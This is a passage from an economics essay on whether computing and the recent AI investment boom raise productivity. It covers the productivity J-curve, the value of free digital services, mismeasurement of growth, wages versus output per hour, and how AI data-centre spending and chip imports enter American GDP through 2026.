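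Surveys of larger numbers of firms give similar results. Brynjolfsson, Hitt, Bresnahan and others found that firms that used a lot of IT and also decentralised their work, for example through self-managing teams, were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

Well-run firms may buy computers, reorganise and grow for unrelated reasons. Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen got round part of this problem in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) by comparing thousands of workplaces in Britain from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, some owned by American multinationals and some by multinationals from elsewhere. All operated under British law and could buy the same machines, but the American-owned ones got more output from a given amount of IT. The advantage was concentrated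 in industries, such as retailing and wholesaling, that had led the speed-up in the United States.

Takeovers give the best evidence that American companies use IT better. Workplaces they bought began to use IT unusually well only after the takeover, while those bought by other multinationals showed no such improvement. A separate survey of managers in several European countries suggested that this was because American firms were quicker to promote and reward good workers and to remove bad ones. The economists estimated that this could account for about half of the gap between American and European productivity growth in 1995–2004.

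This helps to explain why growth in output per hour rose in the United States and fell in France and Germany, although all three could buy the same computers. It doesn't explain why American growth fell by more than half after 2004, since American management presumably did not get worse.

### The productivity J-curve

Oliner and his co-authors argued that official figures understated growth in the late 1990s and overstated it afterwards, because the national accounts leave out most investment in reorganising. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) built a general model of this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*. The curve is named for the shape of measured productivity, which dips when a new technology arrives and later rises above its starting point.

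Suppose a delivery company has 100 workers who each deliver one van-load a day. For two years, ten of them stop driving to plan new routes and write software. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count 90 loads a day from 100 workers. The company is still producing as much as before, but a tenth of its output is now a better way of working, which the statistics omit because it isn't sold. In the third year the ten go back to driving, and the company delivers 104 loads a day, so measured productivity is 4% higher than at the start. The four extra loads are the return on 20 worker-years of planning and programming, though some of the gain may look like technical progress that came without investment.

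Both errors disappear if firms invest at a steady pace, because the missing output then roughly matches the missing input. The curve appears only when hidden investment surges or drops.

The economists used stock market values to estimate hidden investment in the United States. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found that each extra dollar of computers in a company was associated with ten dollars or more of extra market value. Investors can hardly think that a $1,000 computer is worth $10,000, so they must be paying for something that comes with it. That could be better organisation, but it could also be market power or good managers who happen to like computers. Share prices in the late 1990s were also a poor guide to value. The size of the correction for hidden investment is therefore less certain than its direction.

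Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, with hidden investment included, the level of American TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the effect than hardware. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the journal version, gives the same figure for 2017.

These are large amounts of missing output, but they do little to explain the slowdown. Between 2004 and 2017 the gap between corrected and official TFP widened by about 4%, or 0.3% a year. In the Federal Reserve's figures, annual TFP growth fell by 1.3 percentage points after 2003, so the correction could account for at most a quarter of the fall. Even that assumes none of the earlier 11.3% built up from 1996 to 2003, when TFP was growing fast and companies were investing heavily in software. If about a quarter of it did,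 the correction adds as much to growth before the slowdown as after it, and explains none of the fall.

### Delay and bottleneck since 2004

Both accounts allow fast progress in computing alongside slow growth in the economy, and Acemoglu and his co-authors present bottlenecks partly as a reason why delays last so long. But the accounts differ on how the slow growth should end. If firms are slow to reorganise, growth should pick up as they learn, starting with those that invested most and spreading to the rest, whether or not drugs and chemicals improve any faster. If lagging industries are the obstacle, growth should return only when those industries improve, and then quickly. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this last prediction "perhaps even rash".

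Delay explains the 1990s better than a growing imbalance between industries does. It led David to expect a surge before one happened, and it fits the finding that factories that bought computers around 1980 gained most in the 1990s. A growing imbalance should have made the decade worse, but the decade was better.

The delay account does not easily explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, when computers were no longer new. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same theory, Syverson (2022) reported a slowdown in 27 of 32 countries from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and said it had lasted more than fifteen years. Supporters can reply that electrification also went in waves. Syverson showed in 2013 that American productivity growth slowed in the middle of the electric era, from about 1924 to 1932, before speeding up again. Supporters can also say that smartphones,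 cloud computing and AI each began a new delay. That may be true, but a theory that attributes slow growth to investment and fast growth to its later returns is hard to prove wrong over any period shorter than a generation.

Data on individual firms support a version of the delay account in which the leading firms learned to use new technology but their learning did not spread to the others. An OECD study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found that output per worker in the world's leading manufacturing firms grew about 2.8% a year from 2001 to 2013, compared with 0.6% in the others. The leaders were evidently still turning new technology into growth. If the other firms had just been slow to learn, they should have started to catch up within those twelve years, but they fell further behind.

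The bottleneck account fits the long stretch of slow growth better, since it didn't predict a recovery. Its statistical version still has problems with this period, beyond the American estimates stopping in 2007. In the official data, TFP growth in computer and electronics manufacturing slowed sharply after 2009, which brought the industry with the fastest TFP growth much closer to the others. A growing imbalance between computing and other industries therefore can't explain why manufacturing TFP stopped growing in those years.

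Batteries are a fairer test of the theory, because they had lagged behind other technologies and then caught up. Lithium-ion cells became cheap enough in the 2010s for electric cars to compete with petrol ones, and new products followed, as the theory predicted. Productivity in American car making has not surged, but much of the new industry grew up in China and so would not appear in American statistics.

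The newest figures give some support to the view that the gains from computing were delayed. American TFP growth picked up in 2019–24, and most of the increase came from professional and technical services, which use computers heavily. Goods producers outside computing still contributed nothing, so the increase did not depend on them. This is weak evidence, because the period is only five years long and includes a pandemic, and service productivity is hard to measure. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that he updates as results come in, Imas first wrote that the gains from AI found in studies of particular jobs had not reached the national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those figures, he wrote that the gains were beginning to appear there. If productivity growth stays high while drugs, chemicals and construction continue to improve slowly,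 it will be hard to argue that those industries held it back.

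## Consumer evidence: free services, unmeasured quality and household incomes

Studies of firms don't measure the free services that computing gives people at home. In *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen accepted that the internet gives users great enjoyment, but complained that it brought in little revenue and employed few people. In a passage Slate quoted in 2011, he wrote that the big technological gains were coming in "revenue-deficient sectors". Facebook then had about 2,000 employees and Twitter a few hundred. Revenue matters because governments can't tax the enjoyment of a free article, and families can't use it to repay a mortgage.

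The part about revenue now looks wrong. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, took in more than $500 billion between them in 2024, mostly from advertising. The part about jobs has proved more accurate, since the two companies employed about 257,000 people worldwide, roughly an eighth as many as Walmart.

The writer Timothy Lee thought Cowen was using the wrong measure. In *The Great Ephemeralization*, Lee gives the example of Google adding spoken driving directions to millions of Android phones for free, when people had paid hundreds of dollars for separate devices that did the same thing. Drivers were better off, but sales of the devices fell, so Lee concludes that such software raises living standards and lowers measured GDP. But total GDP need not fall, because a driver who no longer needs a $200 device will usually spend the money on something else. The statistics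 still miss the value of the free directions.

The economist Arnold Kling made a similar objection in Econlib (2011). He counts what other people voluntarily do for him over the internet as economic activity, whether or not he pays. He imagines a society so fond of virtual reality that people buy fewer ordinary goods and work less, and argues that its productivity, properly measured, would be far higher than before. Kling is talking about living standards and Cowen largely about money for wages and taxes, so both could be right.

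Cowen also doubted that the unpaid value was very large. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumer surplus from the internet, revisited* (2011), he put it at 2 to 4% of GDP, too little to make up for slow wage growth since 1973. One of his sources, Goolsbee and Klenow's *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, used the time people spent online and what they could have earned in that time to estimate the value at about 2% of "full income", which includes the value of free time.

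Cowen also argued that if another hour online were worth much more than an hour's walk, people would walk less and browse more. This is a good argument about the last hour someone spends online each day, but the first few minutes, when they look up a symptom or a train, could be worth far more. Cowen doubted this too, because demand for books, films and newspapers shows no such hidden value, unlike penicillin, whose first doses can save a life.

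### Paying people to give things up

Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would pay for something minus the price they actually pay. Someone who would pay $100 for a pair of shoes but gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30.

Free services can create consumer surplus without any recorded sale. Suppose three people value a map app at $50, $20 and $5 a month. While the app is free, they spend nothing and their surplus is $75. If the owner starts charging $15 a month for the same app, two of them pay, which adds $30 to consumer spending and raises GDP. Total consumer surplus falls to $40, and the third person stops using the app.

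In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) estimated how much Facebook is worth to its users. They asked each member of a representative sample of American users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for one sum, which varied from $1 to $1,000 across the sample. To give respondents a reason to answer honestly, they carried out the choice of one person in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off the site. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

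They also asked a much larger sample of American internet users a hypothetical version of the question, about giving up a whole category of service for a year. These are the median answers for 2017.

| Service | Payment wanted for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
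| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

Together, these come to more than half of American GDP per person that year. Adding medians is crude, so the total is not a reliable estimate. In Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), Cowen said he found the figure for search engines hard to believe, and that he valued digital maps at close to zero because he mostly didn't know how to use them.

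Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the values are high partly because many people need search and email for their jobs. If so, GDP already includes some of that value in what those people produce at work, and adding the surplus to GDP would count it twice.

Asking people what they would accept to give up a service, rather than what they would pay to keep it, also raises the answers. A person who earns $30,000 a year could not pay $17,530 for a search engine but can ask for that much to give one up. The gap between the two answers can be very large for goods that people are used to getting free. Estimates based on actual purchases tend to be smaller. *How much is social media worth?* (2018) cites one for eBay, whose buyers gained a median of $4 per purchase in 2003, or $7 billion in all, which was less than 0.1 per cent of GDP.

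Hypothetical answers are not always too high, though. Facebook users who faced a real offer wanted about $450 a year to give up Facebook, based on the monthly figure for 2017. That is more than the $322 a year that internet users in general, asked hypothetically, wanted for giving up all social media.

### Adding free services to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure of growth that includes such benefits; the B stands for benefits. In their 2023 draft, combining the two years of the Facebook experiment gives a median of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million American users, this comes to $102 billion in 2017, about half a per cent of GDP. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the whole sum counts as growth, adding 0.05 percentage points a year over 14 years.

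A second method adds 0.11 percentage points to measured growth of 1.83% a year. It values Facebook in 2003 at its reservation price, a price so high that nobody would have used it, and counts the drop from that price as a gain to consumers. Nobody can observe the reservation price, so the economists tried three figures. They prefer $2,152 a year, but they also tried $780, which raises growth to 1.84%, and $8,126, which raises it to 2.20%.

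The same paper estimates the value of smartphone cameras by asking 213 students at a Dutch university how much they would want in return for going a month without their phone's camera. A few had their lenses sealed with signed tape that would break if peeled off. The smoothed median was €68.13 a month, with a plausible range of about €34 to €137. A phone maker pays perhaps $20 to $35 for a phone's camera parts.

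The draft gives inconsistent estimates of what this adds to growth, roughly 0.63 percentage points a year in the abstract and 0.21 in the worked calculation. Only the lower one follows from the stated inputs. 12 million Dutch users at €273 a quarter come to a little under 2% of Dutch GDP, which is about 0.21 points a year when spread over nine years.

Even 0.21 is probably too high, because the calculation treats the phone camera as wholly new. People already took photographs in 2008, and many would have demanded a lot of money to stop. The gain from phone cameras is therefore the surplus they provide minus the surplus people already got from photography. The estimate for Facebook has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Facebook took up time that its users had spent on telephone calls, email and television.

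The largest estimate so far comes from *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), a talk that reported early results from a survey of about 33,000 Americans in December 2024 and March 2025. It put the surplus from 24 categories of digital service at $900 a month, around 18% of average income. The calculation allows for switching within a category, such as between two map apps, but not between categories, such as from social media to news sites. ChatGPT, which half the sample used, had a median value of $25 a month, about the same as bananas. Electricity and running water at home ranked highest among all the items, digital and non-digital.

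### Habit and company

The payment people want for giving up a service doesn't always measure how much good the service does them. A smoker, for example, may want a large sum to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson cites a study by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that attributes 31% of social media use to poor self-control. In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and others paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. They became slightly happier on average, and afterwards they wanted less money to stay away for longer, which suggests that many had overestimated how much they would miss it.

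Other services are valuable to each user mainly because everyone else uses them. In a laboratory test with European students, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median payment students wanted for giving up WhatsApp for a month was €536, against €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter. The students said they used WhatsApp to organise their lives with family and friends. But if the app vanished for everyone, they would all move to another one within days, and each would lose far less than €536.

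Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in 2023. The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the college leave together. The results for Instagram were similar. The usual experiment would count TikTok as a gain of $59 per student, but the students' willingness to pay for everyone to leave implies a loss.

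This criticism hardly applies to search engines or maps, which work just as well for someone whose friends don't use them. It is a reason to distrust the figures for social media and messaging, but the most careful experiments have been done on social media. The largest valuations come from answers to hypothetical questions.

### Whether unmeasured gains explain the slowdown

If statisticians miss most of the value of digital services, growth after 2004 may only look slow. Syverson (2017) tested this idea in four ways in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*.

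Syverson first estimated how much missing output mismeasurement would have to account for. American output per hour grew 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015. By a cautious calculation in his 2016 working paper, GDP in 2015 would have been 15% higher without the slowdown, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. Mismeasurement can explain the whole slowdown only if unrecorded benefits in 2015 were worth $8,400 more per person than in 2004.

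If uncounted digital goods caused the apparent slowdown, the slowdown should have been worst in countries that make or use the most digital technology. Syverson found no such relationship across 30 economies. This evidence is only moderately strong, because 30 countries is a small sample and their slowdowns had other causes as well.

He then compared the missing output of $2.7 trillion with published estimates of the surplus from the internet. Most were less than a tenth of that amount. The largest, which valued people's time online generously, was about a third of it.

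He next examines the companies that would have produced the missing output. For mismeasurement to explain all of it, the digital industries' real revenue would have to have grown five times as much since 2004 as recorded, and their output per hour would have to have risen 363% in 11 years. Even to account for a third of it, these industries would have to have grown several times as fast as recorded. The argument is persuasive for digital goods, but it doesn't address errors elsewhere, such as better medical treatment that the statistics record as higher prices.

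The last test uses national income. Every dollar spent on output is income for somebody, so total income should equal total output. If companies were paying people to make products they then gave away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and the extra income went to profits, not wages.

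Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) examined the price indexes in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They agree that official statistics understate how much computers and communications equipment improved, and that the errors have grown for some products. But the United States made much more of this equipment in 1995–2004 than it has since, so the errors hid more growth in that period. Correcting them makes the measured slowdown in output per hour larger. The gap that Atalay and colleagues found between producer and consumer prices in manufacturing doesn't explain that sector's slowdown either.

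Byrne and his co-authors classify free services differently. In their view, people who use a search engine or a social network are getting more out of their free time. That makes them better off, but it does not mean businesses have become more productive.

Unmeasured gains can therefore be large without explaining a change in the growth rate. If the statistics always miss half a percentage point of growth a year, true growth fell from 3.3% to 1.8%, which is still a drop of 1.5 points. To remove the slowdown, the amount missed each year would have to have risen by 1.5 points.

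Brynjolfsson's newer estimate of $900 a month is larger than any Syverson had to consider. By the same calculation, if all of it had appeared since 2004, it would have added about 0.8 points a year to growth over 20 years, or a little over half of the drop. The true contribution must be a good deal smaller, because most American internet users already had email, Google and Amazon by 2004.

Earlier decades had unmeasured gains as well. Broadcast television was free to viewers, and penicillin was worth far more to patients than it cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valuations for the arrival of radio or television, so they cannot correct the older growth figures. They also cite a 2004 estimate by William Nordhaus that producers capture only about 2% of the total gains from innovation. If producers have always captured so little, free apps are an extreme case of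 a long-standing pattern, and comparing GDP-B for recent years with ordinary GDP for the 1950s would understate the gains of the 1950s relative to recent ones.

### Falling and rising prices in one budget

Free services reach rich and poor on equal terms. Brynjolfsson points out that a billionaire uses the same search engine as everybody else. In a study of 13 countries, he and his colleagues put the median value of Facebook at $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. They concluded that ten popular digital services were worth more relative to income in poorer countries.

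The pattern is less even among the things people pay for. The table gives approximate changes in American consumer prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and each category's rough share of the average household's spending.

| | Price change, 2000–24 | Share of spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics (price of televisions) | −98% | 1% |
| Housing (rent or its equivalent) | +110% | 20% |
| Medical care | +115% | 8% |
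| Education (college tuition) | +180% | 2% |
| All consumer prices | +80% | 100% |
| Hourly pay of non-managers | +115% | – |

Electronics make up such a small share of spending that lower prices for them can do little to offset higher food prices or rents, as in Thiel's example of the grandmother's smartphone.

Most of the saving from falling electronics prices isn't cash, because much of the recorded fall reflects better quality. A family that spent $1,000 on a laptop in 2000 and spends $1,000 on one now gets a much better laptop but has no extra money for the rent. This may be why people do not feel much richer, even though the improvement is real.

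But an hour's wage bought about as much housing and medical care in 2024 as in 2000, so they became more expensive mainly relative to other goods, as the Baumol effect predicts. An hour's wage bought about a quarter less college education, though grants have offset some of the price increase. According to the College Board, the average tuition new in-state students pay at public universities after grants has fallen by roughly two fifths since 2012, adjusted for inflation.

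The averages also don't show who pays. About two thirds of households own their homes, and those with fixed-rate mortgages are largely protected from rising rents. Poorer tenants often spend far more than a fifth of their budget on rent. Education takes 2% of the average budget because most households have nobody in college. The 8% for health care excludes what employers and governments pay. Total health spending is nearly a fifth of GDP, and workers bear part of the employers' share through smaller pay rises.

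### Median incomes and the choice of price index

*It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen*, from Asymptosis, includes figures by the sociologist Lane Kenworthy that help separate the effect of slower growth on the middle family from the effect of a less equal division of the gains.

| Growth, % a year | 1947–73 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 | 1.7 |
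| Median family income | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Growth in the median family's income fell by 2 percentage points. Slower growth in GDP per family accounts for 0.9 points, and the median family's failure to keep up with GDP per family accounts for the other 1.1. Kenworthy calculates that if the median had kept pace after the mid-1970s, it would have been about $90,000 in 2007 instead of $64,000. The split is rough because GDP per family includes the output of people who live alone, and more Americans now do. Cowen used weak median incomes as evidence that innovation had slowed, but on these figures slower innovation can explain at most 0.9 of the 2 points.

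Later data show the same broad pattern. The Census Bureau puts median household income at $83,730 in 2024. After inflation, that is hardly more than in 2019 and a little under 40% more than in 1984, while output per hour roughly doubled over those four decades. But households have become smaller, and the Census figure is measured before taxes and excludes most benefits in kind and employers' health insurance. The Congressional Budget Office adjusts for all of these and finds that the average income of the middle three fifths of households rose by more than half between 1979 and 2019.

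There is a similar gap between productivity and hourly pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, estimates that productivity grew about 80% between 1979 and 2024, while the pay of typical workers grew about 30%.

Economists dispute how much of this gap is real, because productivity and pay figures usually adjust for inflation using different price indexes. Productivity figures use the prices of everything businesses produce, while pay figures use the prices of what consumers buy. Suppose output per hour and hourly pay both double in dollars, while producers' prices rise 25% and consumers' prices rise 40%. Productivity then rises 60% and real pay 43%, although labour's share of income hasn't changed.

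Computing is one reason output prices have risen more slowly than consumer prices. Businesses buy servers and network equipment, whose falling prices hold down the price index for output. Households don't buy this equipment, so they gain from it only if it makes something they do buy cheaper or better. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute calculated in 2015 that the difference between output and consumer prices explained a little under a third of the gap between productivity and median pay since 1973. They attributed the rest to inequality among workers and between workers and owners.

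Economists also disagree about which price index to use when adjusting pay for inflation. Adjusted with the consumer price index, the median weekly earnings of full-time workers rose about 12% between 1979 and 2025. With the consumer price index from the national accounts, which accounts more fully for people switching to cheaper goods, they rose between 35 and 40%. On either index, pay grew much less than output per hour, which more than doubled.

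The evidence suggests that productivity still matters to ordinary workers, though some writers conclude otherwise. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers of Harvard found in 2017 that when American productivity growth rose by one percentage point, growth in median pay rose by about two thirds of a point to a full point. Other forces had held pay down over the decades, but faster productivity growth still raised it. Consistent with this finding, median household income rose by roughly 10% after inflation between 1995 and 1999, when computing was adding most to growth, though very low unemployment also helped.

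## Two investment booms compared: the late 1990s and the AI years

American technology companies are spending heavily on computing for the second time in thirty years. In the late 1990s they bought computers and network equipment for the internet, and since about 2023 they have bought chips and data centres for AI. The AI boom is therefore a new test of whether progress in chips can lift the rest of the economy.

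The two booms are similar in size, at least before imports are subtracted. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, examines how much AI-related investment has added to growth. The first row of this table shows the bank's comparison with the internet years, as reported by the trade publication CFO Dive.

| | Late 1990s boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
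| Addition to GDP growth, before subtracting imports | 0.81 points (2000) | 0.97 points (first three quarters of 2025) |
| Computer prices | falling 32% a year (1995–99) | rising at a rate of 13% a year (third quarter of 2026) |
| Growth in output per hour | 3.25% a year (1996–2003) | 2.2% a year (since late 2019) |
| TFP growth | 1.80% a year (1996–2003) | 0.9% a year (2019–24) |

The productivity figures for the two booms come from slightly different series, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

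Prices are the most striking difference. At the rate prices fell in the late 1990s, a company could buy about 47% more computing each year with the same budget. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that computer prices, after earlier falls, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 because demand for chips was strong. That figure covers only one quarter, and each new generation of AI processors still performs more calculations per dollar. But buyers are not getting the across-the-board price cuts that spread computers through offices in the 1990s.

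If computer prices stopped falling, each computer would also count for less in growth accounting. By Oliner and Sichel's formula, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68% of its price in a year, half of it to make up for the computer's falling price. With steady prices and the same depreciation, it would need to earn only 34%, so a dollar's worth of computers would count for half as much. AI processors may become obsolete faster than office computers did, which would raise the required earnings again.

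### How data-centre spending enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP from spending with the identity

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Virginia. It pays $65 million for imported servers and $35 million for American construction, electrical work and software. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $65 million, and GDP rises by $35 million. Statisticians subtract the imported servers only because they have already counted them as investment, so the imports do not reduce GDP.

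This matters more than it did in 2000 because so much chip and computer manufacturing has since left the United States. AI-related products rose from 15% of American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, minus net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports their results for two quarters.

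| Points of GDP growth, annual rate | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The net contribution was about a third of all growth in early 2026, but very little a few months earlier. It can change this much because servers may arrive in one quarter and go into a data centre in the next.

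The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so every estimate depends on what the economist includes. Soto and colleagues count ordinary office computers and power lines that serve other customers, but leave out network equipment because the official category also covers mobile phones. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), James Knightley of the bank ING puts technology's share of growth at about a third, after trying three definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share was 50% when he included all information-processing equipment, 44% when he kept only computers and software, and 36% when he also subtracted imports.

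A much-quoted calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman gives a far higher share. He found that without data centres and information-processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in early 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation does not subtract imports from this investment or account for how the rest of the economy would have differed without an AI boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other companies would have invested more.

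In the third quarter of 2026 the direct effect nearly vanished, although investment soared. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate put GDP growth at 3.4%, with investment in computers rising at a rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6%, Rainey reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). But the economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much as investment in computers and software added.

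Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US GDP growth in the third quarter. Companies may have imported some of this equipment early because a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, which include the wafers used for chips, was due on 4 December. Consumer and government spending accounted for much of the quarter's growth.

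### Builders and shareholders

The AI boom also affects people who have nothing to do with AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Some of those workers would otherwise have been building something else, so not all of the jobs are a gain for the economy. Baker describes businesses in several regions that can't find construction workers, and says that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. According to Knightley's figures, business investment outside technology fell year on year for six successive quarters up to early 2026. In the late 1990s, by contrast, ordinary equipment and buildings contributed slightly more to growth than before.

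Rising share prices have encouraged wealthy households to spend more. Knightley puts the increase in households' financial assets since late 2022 at $33 trillion and assumes that they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That comes to about $500 billion, which he spreads over the whole period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. Economists usually treat such a rate as annual spending, which would make the effect more than three times as large. But Knightley credits AI with the entire rise in wealth, and some of it would have happened anyway.

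Spending of this kind can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, and it could reverse if share prices fell. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet output per hour kept growing quickly for several years. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence of how much AI can raise productivity.

### Output per hour since 2020

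American productivity growth has picked up, though the pandemic makes the data hard to interpret. In the spring of 2020, restaurants and shops laid off millions of people whose output per hour was below average, so the average jumped. The average fell back when they returned to work.

Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026)). These preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics predate the revision of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, and the bureau had not published a new productivity estimate by 5 December. If the estimate of hours stays the same and most of the extra output came from businesses, the revised third-quarter rate will probably be between 4% and 5%.

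Growth in output per hour is more useful as a long-run average than as a figure for a single quarter. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, the latter revised from 0.8% (Quartz, 2026). Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19, so output per hour is almost 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. By the same kind of calculation, the faster growth of 1996–2003 added about 15% in eight years.

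Some of this improvement appeared only after March 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its count of hours worked between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. The revision raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI deserves most of the credit. Nearly half of the period since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hours worked have also grown very slowly. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), economists link the strong productivity figures partly to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. The figures don't show whether firms are hiring less because AI does some of the work or because they can't find or don't want more staff.

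If AI were responsible, output per hour should be growing faster in industries whose work AI can do. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Output per hour has grown fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the three trends have stayed fairly steady over time, so productivity in the most exposed industries was apparently growing faster before they had much AI to use.

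In manufacturing, output per hour rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. It rose 2.2% among makers of durable goods and fell 1.7% among makers of nondurable goods. In nonfarm business as a whole, workers' real hourly compensation has so far risen about half as much as output per hour, 1.0% over the year compared with 2.1%.

### Whether a fast period has begun

Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the San Francisco Fed examined whether the country has entered a lasting period of high productivity growth. They updated a model that Foerster, Christian Matthes and Lily Seitelman had applied to TFP in 2020. In the model, growth switches between a fast state and a slow one. The model calculates the probability of each state from how likely recent growth would be in either one.

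The reasoning works as follows. Suppose the probability of the fast state is 20% at the start of a year, and that the growth recorded in the year is three times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one. The new probability is

(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

So a good year raises the odds a lot without settling the matter.

Abdelrahman and Foerster estimate a 57% probability of the fast state at the end of 2025 using output per hour, but only 21% using TFP. The estimates differ because companies have been buying so much equipment, which raises output per hour through capital deepening but does not count towards TFP.

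New equipment can also make TFP look too low for a while. A data centre adds to the recorded capital stock when its owner installs the chips, even if customers take another year to make full use of them. Recorded capital then rises with hardly any increase in output, which lowers measured TFP. The unrecorded work of reorganising firms, which produces the productivity J-curve, would hold down both measures.

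The 1990s began in much the same way. When the two economists gave their model only the data up to 1997, both probabilities were rising and output per hour gave the stronger signal, but neither measure made the fast state certain. They used today's revised figures, so the picture was less clear at the time. Mary Daly, who was starting her career at the San Francisco Fed in those years, recalls in a speech published by the bank that official productivity figures hardly changed after the first wave of investment. Alan Greenspan, then the head of the Federal Reserve, distrusted those figures, and later revisions proved him right. He doubted them because executives were telling him about real savings. Trucking companies, for example, were using satellite positioning to avoid driving empty trucks.

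This precedent is encouraging but limited, since the test covers only the one boom known to have succeeded. A model can produce mixed signals before a surge or a disappointment. Running it on data that end just before failed booms would show how often such signals are not followed by a surge.

### How far AI use has spread

Surveys differ widely on how many people and firms use AI. Rubinton and Patro report that in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 37% of American workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Computers took longer to reach that share. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger estimate that about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% did in 1989, eight years after IBM launched its personal computer. The surge in productivity came about six years later.

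The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Fortune reported that by late 2026 about a quarter said they had, and that the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less, so the companies that say yes employ well over a quarter of the workforce.

Many firms that use AI do very little with it. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a paper published in February 2026. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI averaged about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

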